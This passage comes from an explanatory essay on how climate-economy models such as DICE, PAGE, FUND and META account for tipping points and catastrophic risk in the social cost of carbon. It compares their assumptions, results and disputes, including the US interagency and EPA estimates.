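Methane hydrates are ice-like deposits under the sea floor that may release gas as the water warms. They account for more than half of the total increase in the social cost of carbon, though Dietz and colleagues accept that they are perhaps the most uncertain of the eight tipping points. Hydrates alone raise the social cost of carbon by 4.1 to 49.2 per cent, depending on how much methane escapes. Without them, the other seven would raise it by about 11 per cent, and the figure in DICE-2023 would probably be closer to 0.5 per cent of output than to 1 per cent.

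Some of the other effects are small because the modules include few of the ways the change could hurt people. In the Amazon module, the dying forest releases 50 billion tonnes of carbon over 50 years, about five years of current emissions from fossil fuels and industry. The model assigns no cost to the loss of species or of anything else the forest provides. The two ice-sheet modules project less sea-level rise than the models the IPCC reviewed for its 2013 report, so their cost estimates are probably too low as well.

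Modelling the melting of Arctic ice and snow lowers the social cost of carbon. Ice and snow reflect sunlight, so losing them adds to warming, and standard estimates of climate sensitivity already include this effect at a constant strength. But as the ice and snow shrink, each further degree of warming melts less of them and so adds less extra heat. The module therefore gives slightly more warming at first and less later.

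A weaker Atlantic circulation reduces damage in META because the model counts only its effects on temperature. North-western Europe warms less, so several large economies there avoid some of the harm from heat. This benefit outweighs the extra damage in parts of central Asia. Every slowdown that Dietz and colleagues tried lowers the social cost of carbon, by between 0.7 and 5.7 per cent. The largest reduction comes from the most severe case, in which the circulation loses two-thirds of its strength.

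That result is almost the reverse of the assumption in DICE-99. Nordhaus and Boyer raised their estimate of catastrophic loss because of these same currents, and assumed western Europe would lose 44 per cent of its income. Neither treatment is convincing, because the 44 per cent was a judgement with no calculation behind it, and META leaves out changes in rainfall, winds and marine life, as Dietz and colleagues acknowledge.

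### The spread of outcomes

A few runs with very large increases pull the average increase up to 24.5 per cent, which is higher than the result in three-quarters of the runs. The median is 18.8 per cent, the 75th percentile 22.5 per cent and the 99.5th percentile 132.2 per cent. When Dietz and colleagues also varied the emissions scenario, the discount rate and the form of damage, the average rose to 42.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from −0.3 to 186 per cent. In about a tenth of these runs, tipping points at least doubled the social cost of carbon.

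Two assumptions sharply raise the amount that tipping points add to the social cost of carbon. If consumption loses value faster as people get richer, which in META also means that they dislike risk more, the average increase is 58.2 per cent but the median is only 22.0, because the worst runs pull the average up. If heat permanently sets back growth, the increase is 87 per cent of a cost that is already thousands of dollars a tonne. Dietz and colleagues do not think the evidence supports that extreme assumption.

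Tipping points also make future world consumption per person more uncertain, widening its spread, relative to the average, by 79 per cent in 2050 and 34 per cent in 2100. DICE-2023 includes only the average loss from tipping points and leaves out this added uncertainty.

### From their curve to DICE

Dietz and colleagues summarized their runs in a curve that other modellers could add to their own damage functions. On that curve, tipping points cost about 1 per cent of world consumption at 3 °C of warming and about 1.4 per cent at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus used only the 3 °C estimate and assumed that the loss grows with the square of temperature, so tipping points in DICE-2023 cost 4 per cent of output at 6 °C, nearly three times the original estimate.

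The original curve flattens mainly because the effect of melting ice and snow weakens as the world warms. The way the loss is measured may also contribute. Dietz and colleagues measure it against consumption in a world without climate damage, and as ordinary warming does more damage, there is less consumption left for tipping points to reduce.

The two curves meet at 3 °C, but the DICE-2023 curve is much steeper there, and the price of carbon depends on the slope. At 3 °C, the DICE-2023 curve rises by 0.67 percentage points per degree, while a curve through zero and the two points of Dietz and colleagues rises by about 0.23. Tipping points therefore raise the social cost of carbon by almost half in DICE-2023, from roughly $45 to $66, compared with a quarter in META. The quadratic in DICE-99 had a similar effect.

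The 1 per cent figure is consistent with a rough check. In META, including tipping points raises warming from 2 °C to 2.3 °C. Under the other two parts of the DICE-2023 damage function, that extra 0.3 °C would cost 0.30 per cent of output, while the allowance for tipping points at 2 °C is 0.44 per cent. The remaining 0.14 percentage points would have to cover damage from sea-level rise and changes in the monsoon, which seems plausible.

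The transfer also loses the timing of the damage. In META, part of each year's loss comes from earlier warming, and a collapsing ice sheet keeps raising the sea level regardless of later temperatures. In DICE-2023, as in DICE-99, the loss falls as soon as the world cools. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their function captures such cumulative effects only indirectly, if at all.

### The dispute with Keen and colleagues

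In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* (2022), Keen, Lenton and colleagues criticised the 1.4 per cent figure for 6 °C of warming. The earth was last that warm about 40 million years ago, and they found it inconceivable that people could lose the critical elements of the present climate and be only 1.4 per cent poorer. In *Reply to Keen et al.* (2022), Dietz, Rising and colleagues pointed out that the figure is the extra damage from tipping points, on top of much larger damage from warming itself. They also repeated that their numbers are probably too low.

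The reply corrects a misreading, but the objection is still partly valid. In META, tipping points harm people only by changing temperatures, raising the sea level or disturbing the Indian monsoon. At 6 °C, most of the harm may come in other ways. This matters less for DICE-2023 than the letter might suggest, because DICE-2023 uses its own allowance of 4 per cent of output at 6 °C. But META has the same gaps at 3 °C, where DICE-2023 relies on the original estimate.

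Most of the letter concerns the function that Dietz and colleagues use for damage without a market price, which they borrowed from MERGE, another climate-economy model. MERGE's developers assumed a loss of 2 per cent of income at 2.5 °C and drew a quadratic through that one point. Keen and colleagues object that the 2 per cent came from environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when the world had warmed by only 0.5 °C. A quadratic through 2 per cent at 0.5 °C would put the loss at 100 per cent of income at about 3.5 °C.

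Dietz and colleagues have the stronger argument. They used the function in only one sensitivity test, where it raised the effect of tipping points from 24.5 to 26.9 per cent. Keen and colleagues are right that MERGE's single point was arbitrary, but theirs is no better. As Dietz and colleagues reply, the alternative curve seems to assume, wrongly, that all American environmental spending in the 1990s was for climate change.

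Keen and colleagues make a stronger case about the Atlantic circulation. The module comes from a study by Anthoff, Estrada and Tol, who concluded that losing the circulation would raise world GDP. Keen and colleagues contrast this with research that predicts a catastrophic fall in food production, and the reply does not address that point. The module lowers the social cost of carbon by only 1.4 per cent, so removing it would make little difference, but replacing it with one that included harvests might make a large one.

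Later evidence is mostly about ordinary damage, but it also affects estimates for tipping points. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* concludes that damage estimates based on observed weather are far higher than earlier model projections, and that even the higher estimates may understate the harm from some tipping points. In META, tipping points do most of their damage by adding to warming, so if each degree does more damage than economists had thought, tipping points do too, roughly in proportion. The increase of a quarter in the social cost of carbon may therefore hold up better than the 1 per cent of output that Barrage and Nordhaus kept, because a fixed 1 per cent stays the same however much the estimate of ordinary damage changes. Their choice has wide influence because DICE is still the most popular model of its kind, according to *Modeling Uncertainty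 in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025).

### Compared with DICE-99

The allowance for tipping points looks like a slightly smaller version of the catastrophe figure from DICE-99. The table uses Nordhaus and Boyer's original catastrophe curve.

| | DICE-99 | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | Any collapse that costs about 30 per cent of world income | Eight named physical changes |
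| What it measures | Willingness to pay to remove the risk | Average loss across many model runs |
| At 2.5 °C (% of output) | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| At 3 °C (% of output) | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| At 6 °C (% of output) | 6.94 | 4.00 |
| Share of total damage at 2.5 °C | 68% | 32% |

Catastrophe's share of total damage fell mostly because estimates of other damage rose. At 2.5 °C of warming, damage excluding catastrophe was 0.48 per cent of output in the regional estimates of 2000, and damage excluding tipping points is 1.47 per cent in DICE-2023. Even if the catastrophe estimate had stayed at 1.02 per cent of output, its share would have dropped to 41 per cent.

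The amounts are hard to compare because Nordhaus and Boyer included people's aversion to risk, while Dietz and colleagues averaged losses. Without risk aversion, the DICE-99 figure at 2.5 °C is a 1.2 per cent chance of a 30 per cent loss, or 0.36 per cent of output, compared with 0.69 per cent in DICE-2023. By that measure, the estimated average loss nearly doubled between 1999 and 2023, even though the published figure fell.

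Allowing for risk aversion would change DICE-2023's 1 per cent very little. Suppose that average came from a one-in-four chance of losing 4 per cent of income. (Some of META's runs have losses above 4 per cent.) With the DICE-99 formula and a risk aversion of 4, people would pay 1.09 per cent to remove that risk. For the DICE-99 gamble they would pay more than twice the expected loss, because losing 30 per cent of income is much worse than losing 4 per cent.

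An advantage of the newer figure is that researchers can correct it piece by piece. If glaciologists revise their view of an ice sheet, someone can change the module for that ice sheet and rerun META. Simon Dietz and Felix Koninx published a further study of the Antarctic ice in 2022, which the London School of Economics lists among the project's papers. DICE-2023 does not contain the modules, though, so its single coefficient stays the same until a modeller refits it.

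META does not model hunger leading to war or migration bringing down governments. Barrage and Nordhaus list social unrest among the effects that published damage studies generally omit, so only the 0.5 per cent adjustment could cover a collapse like the one in DICE-99. That adjustment also has to cover lost species, ocean acidification and extreme weather. Adding the old catastrophe estimate to the new damage function would therefore double-count little damage. It would raise the loss at 3 °C from 3.12 to about 4.3 per cent of output, and the social cost of carbon by roughly two-fifths. The old estimate is based on a 1994 survey, however, and the case for adding it is no stronger than that survey.

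## How do the PAGE and FUND models treat the same risk?

In 2010 the US government combined three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, to estimate the cost of carbon dioxide emissions. Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge developed PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) in 1991 for European policymakers, and Richard Tol developed FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) in the early 1990s. In DICE, Nordhaus converted the risk of catastrophe into a yearly loss that is sure to happen. In PAGE, Hope made catastrophe possible only above a threshold temperature, and Tol left the risk out of FUND.

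### The discontinuity in PAGE

In *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002*, Hope (2006) calls the catastrophe a "discontinuity". He does not specify the event, though he gives the melting of the Greenland ice sheet as an example. He added it to the 2002 version of PAGE because the IPCC had listed such events among its five reasons for concern about climate change. He describes it with three numbers: a threshold temperature, the number of percentage points by which the chance of the event rises with each degree above the threshold, and the share of GDP that the European Union loses if it happens. Other regions lose more or less than the EU.

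Hope considers all of this very uncertain, so he gives each input a range. The program draws a value from every range, runs the model and repeats this thousands of times. The table gives the lowest, most likely and highest value of each input. The figures for PAGE09, the next version, come from Hope's *The Social Cost of CO2 from the PAGE09 Model* (2011).

| Input | PAGE2002 | PAGE09 |
|---|---|---|
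| Threshold (°C above pre-industrial) | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Rise in the chance per degree above it (percentage points) | 1, 10, 20 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Loss in the EU (% of GDP) | 5, 10, 20 | 5, 15, 25 |
| Time over which the loss builds up (years) | none | 20, 50, 200 |

Suppose the world warms by 4 °C. With the most likely values in PAGE09, this is one degree above the threshold for a discontinuity, so the chance of one is 20 per cent. Multiplying by a loss of 15 per cent gives an expected loss of 3 per cent of the EU's GDP. With the most likely values in PAGE2002, there is no risk because the threshold is 5 °C. However, some draws have a lower threshold, and averaging over all the ranges gives a chance of 1.5 per cent and an expected loss of 0.18 per cent.

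The next table repeats this averaging at other temperatures and adds DICE-99 without risk aversion. The losses are for the EU in PAGE and for the world in DICE-99.

| Warming | PAGE2002: chance (%) | PAGE2002: expected loss (%) | PAGE09: chance (%) | PAGE09: expected loss (%) | DICE-99: chance (%) | DICE-99: expected loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
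| 3 °C | 0.2 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 4 °C | 1.5 | 0.18 | 20 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 6 °C | 12 | 1.4 | 60 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 2.04 |

At 2.5 °C, the risk of catastrophe in both versions of PAGE is well below the DICE-99 figure, but at 6 °C the risk in PAGE09 is nearly nine times that in DICE-99. The two models therefore differ mainly in the temperature at which the risk becomes serious.

These are the chances that the discontinuity has happened by the time the world reaches a given temperature, not chances per year. In Hope's runs without climate policy, warming averages just under 4 °C in 2100 and just under 6 °C in 2200. The discontinuity has happened in about 20 per cent of those runs by 2100 and 50 per cent by 2200.

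### Where the numbers came from

For PAGE2002, Hope cites the IPCC for the threshold and the loss but gives no source for the probability. The sources for PAGE09 are more specific but overlap with DICE and FUND. The lowest loss, 5 per cent, comes from a study of a 10-metre rise in sea level that used an earlier version of FUND, according to the National Academies. The highest, 25 per cent, comes from Nordhaus's 1994 survey, but the survey specified that loss in its question, so it provides no evidence that a catastrophe would cost that much.

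PAGE2002 produces odd regional losses because Hope multiplied the EU's loss by the same regional factors he used for gradual damage: 2.5 for India, 0.25 for the United States and −0.35 for eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. With the average EU loss of 11.7 per cent of GDP, India would lose 29 per cent and the United States 3 per cent, while eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union would gain 4 per cent from a global catastrophe. In DICE-99, the United States loses 22 per cent in the same event. No region gains in PAGE09, where the other regions' losses are 0.4 to 0.8 times the EU's before an adjustment for income.

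PAGE2002 used random draws but, like DICE, counted catastrophe as an expected loss. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon explained in its 2013 update that the model multiplied the probability by the loss and added the product to other damage. The threshold could vary between runs, but no run simulated an actual catastrophe. In PAGE09, each run either has the event or does not. *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model* (Hope 2011) also describes spreading the loss over time, since an ice sheet would not do all its harm in the year it began to collapse. Once the event happens, it is permanent.

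### How much of the carbon price it explains

In PAGE2002, adding the discontinuity raised the average cost of a tonne of carbon by 16 per cent, or about $2.60, to $19. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, that is roughly 70 cents of the $5 cost. The share is small partly because the event would probably not happen before the 22nd century and Hope discounted damage at 4 to 5 per cent a year.

Hope does not separate out the discontinuity's effect in PAGE09, but it clearly matters more there. Without climate policy, the average cost is $102 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but it is only about $50 if every input is set to its average value. Much of the difference comes from a few extreme runs. Hope calculates the cost by adding 100 billion tonnes of emissions, and in about 300 of 10,000 runs this brings the catastrophe forward, for example from 2100 to 2075. A few of those runs give a cost of around $5,000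 a tonne.

In a scenario with deep emissions cuts, the chance of a discontinuity by 2200 falls to about 1.5 per cent and the average cost to $53. Hope attributes the drop in cost to the smaller chance of catastrophe, but some of it must come from gradual damage, which also rises more slowly at lower temperatures.

Other choices had larger effects than the discontinuity. In *New insights from the PAGE09 model*, Hope (2011) compares his average of $106 with the $81 from the version of PAGE2002 used in the Stern Review. Valuing damage from the standpoint of an average EU resident, rather than an average person in the world, multiplied the result by 4.3, and higher discount rates divided it by 2.7. When he ran both versions with the same inputs, the average rose from $28 in PAGE2002 to $100 in PAGE09. ICF International's *Improving the Assessment and Valuation of Climate Change Impacts* (2011),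 a report on two US government workshops, lists his reasons for the increase: less effective adaptation, a higher chance of a discontinuity, more room for very large losses, and a change in the year of the dollars.

### The Stern Review

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, made PAGE famous. It concluded from PAGE2002 that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5 per cent of world output, or as much as 20 per cent on the broadest definition of damage. Several economists, including Nordhaus, accused Stern of exaggerating.

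Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?*, argued that Stern's damage estimates may well have been too low. Hope was a co-author, and the paper used the yearly results behind Stern's headline figures. The average loss in 2100 was only 2.2 per cent of world GDP, of which catastrophe accounted for 0.3 percentage points. For the United States, the average loss was 0.4 per cent of GDP, of which catastrophe accounted for 0.1 points.

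Stern's larger figures reflect damage after 2100, which keeps much of its value at his low discount rate (1.4 per cent a year on average). That damage would have lost almost all its value at the higher rates in Hope's earlier work. The discount rate therefore matters especially for catastrophe, which PAGE2002 places mostly in the 22nd century.

Ackerman and colleagues objected to three of Stern's inputs. PAGE2002 assumed that rich countries could avoid nearly all economic damage at almost no cost, its gradual damage rose too slowly with temperature, and it understated the risk of catastrophe. The last objection is the strongest, because the Stern Review itself suggested that ice sheets could be at risk well below 5 °C. They lowered the most likely threshold for catastrophe from 5 to 3 °C and doubled the most likely rise in its probability from 10 to 20 percentage points per degree. The table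 shows how the loss in 2100 changed, as a percentage of world GDP.

| Run of PAGE2002 | Catastrophe | All damage |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's inputs | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Without adaptation | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Also with a likelier catastrophe and steeper gradual damage | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| The same inputs, 83rd percentile of runs | 4.8 | 10.8 |

The 10.8 per cent in Ackerman and colleagues' abstract is not comparable with the 2.2 per cent from Stern that they put beside it. Stern's figure is an average, while theirs is the upper end of what the IPCC would call likely. Theirs also leaves out adaptation, although they expect a good deal of it. Their correction for catastrophe is more persuasive on its own. PAGE2002 assumes no adaptation to catastrophe, so their 2.6 per cent can directly replace Stern's 0.3. That would raise total damage in 2100 to about 4.5 per cent of GDP, twice Stern's figure, with catastrophe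 making up more than half of it.

The new inputs were also a judgement. Ackerman and colleagues cite research suggesting that catastrophe is possible at 2 °C, but none showing why its probability should rise by 20 percentage points per degree. Hope then used their ranges for both the threshold and the probability in PAGE09, citing their paper as the source for the probability. A probability first used to test Stern's assumptions thus became the default in a model that the US government adopted.

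EcoEquity's *The Worth of an Ice Sheet* (2009) criticized Stern's treatment of catastrophe on similar grounds. Stern had advised against trying to keep greenhouse gases below 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, which in effect gave up on limiting warming to 2 °C. EcoEquity argued that people who supported the 2 °C limit because of the risk of catastrophe had good reason to reject his conclusion.

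### FUND

FUND has no term for catastrophe. It divides the world into 16 regions and has separate equations for farming, forestry, water, energy use, sea-level rise, ecosystems, disease and storms. Some losses depend on how fast the world warms as well as how much, and richer populations are less vulnerable. Carbon dioxide helps crops grow, and warming saves money on heating, so moderate warming can be a net benefit.

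FUND's uncertain inputs can still produce bad outcomes, such as higher losses from disease, cooling costs and storms if the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide. But harm can only come through the sectors Tol chose, and their equations limit it. The loss in farming, for instance, cannot exceed the value of the farming sector, which is only 2 to 3 per cent of GDP in the United States. A collapse in harvests would cost far more than the lost crops were worth, because people cannot do without food.

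Tol attributes the omission to a lack of evidence. In a 2009 article quoted in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010), he called extreme climate scenarios one of the "big unknowns", along with lost species and political violence. He wrote that nobody understood the causes or effects of such scenarios well, that each seemed unlikely, and that few studies had examined them. He also accepted that they could happen fairly quickly and at substantial cost.

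Tol's decision to leave catastrophe out of FUND is reasonable for someone who builds a model from published studies of each sector. A study by Tol and his colleagues found that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would slightly raise world GDP, which was some evidence that one feared event would be mild. But leaving catastrophe out has the same effect on the result as setting its expected cost to zero, and Tol did not claim that it was zero. Hope followed the opposite rule in PAGE. He quoted two specialists in risk analysis, who advised that poorly understood parts of a problem "must not be ignored" and that rough estimates are better than none. Hope's rule is better for setting a carbon price, provided that readers can see how rough the estimate is.

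### Three models, one average

The interagency group ran DICE-2007, PAGE2002 and FUND with the same five scenarios for growth and emissions, the same range for climate sensitivity and the same discount rates. It weighted the models equally and estimated an average cost of $21 for a tonne emitted in 2010, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The table averages the group's results over the five scenarios, in 2007 dollars.

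| Model | Catastrophe | Average at 5% | Average at 3% | Average at 2.5% | 95th percentile at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007 | Certain yearly loss | $9 | $28 | $42 | $56 |
| PAGE2002 | Probability times loss, uncertain inputs | $7 | $30 | $49 | $112 |
| FUND | None | −$1 | $6 | $14 | $35 |

DICE and PAGE give similar estimates of the social cost of carbon at a 3 per cent discount rate, although catastrophe made up about two-thirds of the damage in DICE-2007 at 2.5 °C of warming and a much smaller share in PAGE2002. DICE gives the higher cost at a 5 per cent discount rate and PAGE at 2.5 per cent, which is consistent with PAGE's worst damage coming later. PAGE's estimates also have a much longer tail, because DICE used the same damage function in every run.

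Without FUND, the average at a 3 per cent discount rate would have been $29 instead of $21. The absence of a catastrophe in FUND explains only part of that gap, because the model also has lower gradual damage. Still, equal weighting gave a model with no catastrophe a third of the weight in the official figure, though the group did not argue that there was a one-in-three chance of zero risk.

The group compared the models directly and reported that the chance of catastrophe at 2.5 °C was near zero in PAGE and 4 per cent in DICE. It also wrote that DICE ignored risk aversion. Both statements about DICE are doubtful, because the catastrophe figure in DICE-2007 probably still included risk aversion, in which case the chance would be closer to 1.2 per cent.

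The group warned that the models might underestimate the cost of carbon because they did not properly represent tipping points, the spread of harm from one region or sector to another (including threats to security), or losses of nature that no amount of extra consumption could replace. It used damage functions that the modellers had calibrated at moderate temperatures. It also left open whether people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. US rules for regulatory analysis generally assume that they would not. Largely because they might, the group published a fourth figure of $65, the 95th percentile at a 3 per cent discount rate.

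In 2013 the group switched to newer versions of the models, including DICE-2010 and PAGE09. The cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 rose from $26 to $42 at a 3 per cent discount rate. Catastrophe was more likely in PAGE09, which pushed the figure up, but so much else in PAGE had changed that the group could not say by how much. FUND still did not include catastrophe. The National Academies later found that DICE and PAGE gave four times as much damage in 2100 as FUND for the same scenario.

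### The 2023 method and the 2025 withdrawal

In late 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced all three models with three newer sets of damage estimates. Two of these, including one from the GIVE model, add up separate studies of harm such as deaths from heat, lost crops, energy costs and coastal flooding. The third is a curve fitted to published estimates of total damage, much like Nordhaus's since 2013. The first two have no equivalent of PAGE's discontinuity or the DICE-99 catastrophe. However, the EPA took more account of risk by discounting each simulated future according to its own economic growth, so a loss counts for more in a future where people are poorer.

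EPA's central estimate was $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than three times the 2013 figure. The increase came from the lower discount rate and higher estimates of ordinary damage, especially deaths, not from higher estimates of catastrophic loss.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the interagency group, withdrew its estimates and directed EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Under that guidance, most federal analyses count neither the gradual damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide nor the risk of catastrophe.

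## What changes when the catastrophe is a random, lasting event?

In PAGE09 the catastrophe strikes at random, but nobody in the model can respond to it, because the modeller fixes the path of emissions beforehand. Several economists have rewritten DICE so that a tipping event may begin in any year, cannot be undone and becomes more likely as the world warms. A "social planner", the imaginary government whose choices DICE works out, then sets the carbon price knowing the risk but not the date. With Nordhaus's own assumptions about discounting, adding such events raises the optimal carbon price to between one and a half times and nearly twice its original level. With other assumptions about how people weigh risk and time, it rises almost eightfold. Events that take a thousand years or more to unfold, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, barely change it.

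### How the event enters the model

A hazard rate ties the risk to the temperature. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, use DSICE, a version of DICE-2007 in which the chance that the event begins in a given year is:

p = 1 − exp(−0.0025 × (T − 1))

T is the warming since 1900 in °C, and the chance of tipping is zero below 1 °C. It is about 0.25 per cent a year at 2 °C and about 0.5 per cent at 3 °C, so a world that stayed at 3 °C for a century would have a 39 per cent chance of tipping. Lontzek and colleagues derived the 0.0025 coefficient from a 2009 survey in which climate scientists estimated how likely various tipping points were by 2200.

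Once the event begins, output falls by 0.2 percentage points a year for 50 years, until it is 10 per cent lower for good. The share of output that survives all damage is:

(1 − J) / (1 + 0.0028388 × T²)

J is the loss from the event. It is zero until the event begins, then rises to 0.10 and stays there. If the world later cools, the ordinary damage in the denominator falls but J does not. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the smooth allowance in DICE.

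The planner now needs one plan for the time before the event and another for the time after it. Muttoni formulates a version of DICE this way in a report for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, with a random time at which the world switches from the first plan to the second. DSICE solves the problem backwards. It starts 600 years ahead and finds the best choice for every combination of capital, carbon, temperature and tipping state. It then steps back a year and repeats the search, accounting for the two things that could happen next, until it reaches the present.

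In the 1990s, Gjerde and colleagues built a model in which the hazard rate of a catastrophe rose with temperature to the power of 1.5. After the event, people's welfare fell permanently to its 1990 level or, in a harsher case, to zero. The loss from a fall to the 1990 level depended on its date, ranging from mild if it came soon to ruinous if it came after two centuries of growth. They set the hazard from the mean probability of 4.8 per cent in Nordhaus's 1994 survey.

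Lontzek and colleagues describe that survey in more detail in the supplement to their accepted manuscript, *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, the three natural scientists put the chance of catastrophe at 12.3 per cent on average, and the eight economists from outside environmental economics put it at 0.4 per cent. The ratio is about 30, so Nordhaus's remark about a factor of 30 did refer to the chance of a calamity. For 6 °C by 2175, the mean of all the answers was 12.1 per cent, compared with the 3.4 per cent that Nordhaus and Boyer started from.

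### Hidden thresholds or a steady risk

Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger describe the risk differently. In their models each tipping point has a fixed threshold temperature that nobody knows. The planner considers every temperature between the present one and an upper limit equally likely, so the chance of crossing the threshold in the next year is:

h = (T_next − T_now) / (T_max − T_now)

If the tipping threshold has an upper limit of 7.8 °C, warming from 2.00 to 2.02 °C carries a 0.34 per cent chance (0.02 / 5.8) of crossing it. If no tipping occurs, the planner learns that 2.02 °C is safe. The risk ends if the temperature stops rising, whereas in DSICE a world that stabilized at 2 °C would still face a 22 per cent chance of tipping during the following century.

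Lontzek and colleagues object that the climate might tip even in a year when the temperature falls, which Lemoine and Traeger rule out. A slow-responding ice sheet could also have passed its threshold at a temperature that still seems safe. But DSICE oddly implies that a world that had spent 500 years at 2 °C without tipping would be in as much danger as in the first year, although those 500 years should surely reassure people.

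The two groups also disagree about what happens after the event. In Lemoine and Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014), the event changes the climate itself, so that either each doubling of carbon dioxide causes more warming or the oceans and land absorb carbon more slowly. Lontzek and colleagues call these changes implausible because they take full effect at once. They write that current assessments suggest methane released by warming might add up to about 10 per cent to that warming over a century, and that ice sheets take centuries or millennia to retreat. That criticism is sound, though it concerns when the harm occurs more than whether it occurs.

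### The same expected loss in two forms

This example shows why a random event can make emissions more costly than a smooth deduction with the same expected loss. A world has an income of $100 a year, no growth and a discount rate of 3 per cent. It has warmed by 3 °C, so under the DSICE hazard it has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an event that permanently cuts its income by 20 per cent.

After the event people lose $20 a year for ever, which is worth 20 / 0.03, or $667, at that moment. But they will wait 200 years for it on average, and discounting reduces the $667 to a seventh:

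667 × 0.005 / (0.03 + 0.005) = $95

A second world loses $2.86 every year, with no random event. Discounted at 3 per cent, those losses are also worth $95, so the expected losses are equal.

Suppose that extra emissions make both worlds 0.1 °C warmer for one year. A single tonne has the same effect on a tiny scale. If the modeller has matched the deduction to the gamble at every temperature, the deduction in the second world rises from $2.86 to $2.98 for that year. The extra warming costs $0.12, and when it ends the deduction returns to $2.86.

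In the first world, the extra warming raises that year's chance of the event from 0.5 to 0.525 per cent. If the event happens, people are $571 worse off, the $667 less the $95 of expected loss they already faced. The extra warming therefore costs 0.00025 × 571, or $0.14. This is about a sixth more than in the second world, because the loss continues after the extra warming has ended.

Risk aversion adds a larger amount. With relative risk aversion of 4, a 20 per cent loss counts for about 1.6 times its size, and the cost of the extra warming rises from $0.14 to $0.23, nearly twice the cost with the smooth deduction.

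The size of this gap depends partly on which version of DICE is compared with the random event. Nordhaus and Boyer's deduction in DICE-99 already allowed for risk aversion, so it omits only the first effect, whereas the tipping allowance in DICE-2023 omits both. The first effect shrinks the longer the extra warming lasts, and it would disappear if the warming were permanent.

The shape of the damage curve also matters. If the deduction grew with the square of temperature, as in DICE, and were still $2.86 at 3 °C, the extra 0.1 °C would cost $0.19. So if people are indifferent to risk, a steep smooth curve can lead to a higher carbon price than a random event does.

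### How much the carbon price rises

Lemoine and Traeger extended their work to three tipping points at once in a January 2014 draft, *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*. The first raises the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide from 3 to 5 °C. The second halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the air. The third makes damage grow with the cube of temperature instead of the square. They chose the upper limit of 7.8 °C so that the planner in 2005 expects the first of the three thresholds to lie at 2.5 °C.

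*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) adds five events to a version of DICE-2013R: a reorganisation of the Atlantic circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon forest and a more persistent El Niño. Each event has its own hazard rate, economic loss and time scale, and each can change the chances of the others.

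The table compares the three designs using the discounting and risk aversion of the original DICE versions. Prices are in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, converted where necessary from prices per tonne of carbon.

| | Lemoine and Traeger | Lontzek and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | DICE-2007 without its catastrophe allowance | DICE-2007 | DICE-2013R |
| Events | Three | One, standing for any of five | Five, linked |
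| Effect of an event | Changes in the climate or the damage curve | Output 10% lower | Output 5 to 15% lower |
| Time to unfold | None | 50 years | 50 to 1,500 years |
| Year of the price | 2015 | 2005 | 2010 |
| Price without events | $5.70 | $10.00 | $15 |
| Price with events | $11 | $15.20 | $28 |
| Increase | 93% | 51% | 87% |

*Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), the published version of Lemoine and Traeger's draft, confirms that the three tipping points nearly double the optimal tax. It also finds that they lower peak warming on the optimal path by about 1 °C.

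These increases look similar but start from different baselines. Lemoine and Traeger first removed the part of the DICE-2007 damage function that Nordhaus had included to cover catastrophes, which they say made up about half of the damage at 1 °C of warming. Lontzek and colleagues left it in, so their price of $10 without tipping already includes Nordhaus's smooth allowance for catastrophe, and the random event is added to that.

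Catastrophe was 68 per cent of damage at 2.5 °C in DICE-2007, so as a rough correction, removing it would cut the $10 to about $3. Adding the $5.20 that Lontzek and colleagues attribute to tipping gives about $8, slightly less than Nordhaus's own price. Lemoine and Traeger's $11 for 2015 is also slightly less than the $12 or so that DICE-2007 gives for that year with its smooth allowance for catastrophe.

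Making the catastrophe random and irreversible therefore did not by itself justify a higher carbon price than the one in the 2007 model. Random events make the price much higher only in comparison with a model that includes no catastrophe or a very small one. DICE-2013R is closer to such a model than the 2007 version is, because its allowance for catastrophe was much smaller, so the overlap in Cai and colleagues' result is also small.

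The results also depend on the assumed event. Lontzek and colleagues ran 32 combinations, with losses from 2.5 to 20 per cent of output, time scales from 5 to 500 years and two hazard rates. Doubling the final loss roughly doubled the extra tax, and slower events added less to it. Their most severe test assumed an event that cuts output by 30 per cent within five years, with nearly twice the default hazard rate. It raised the 2005 price from $10 to about $76 a tonne of carbon dioxide. That event is close to the catastrophe in DICE-99, but Nordhaus and Boyer assumed a much smaller chance of it.

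### Impatience matters more than fear of risk

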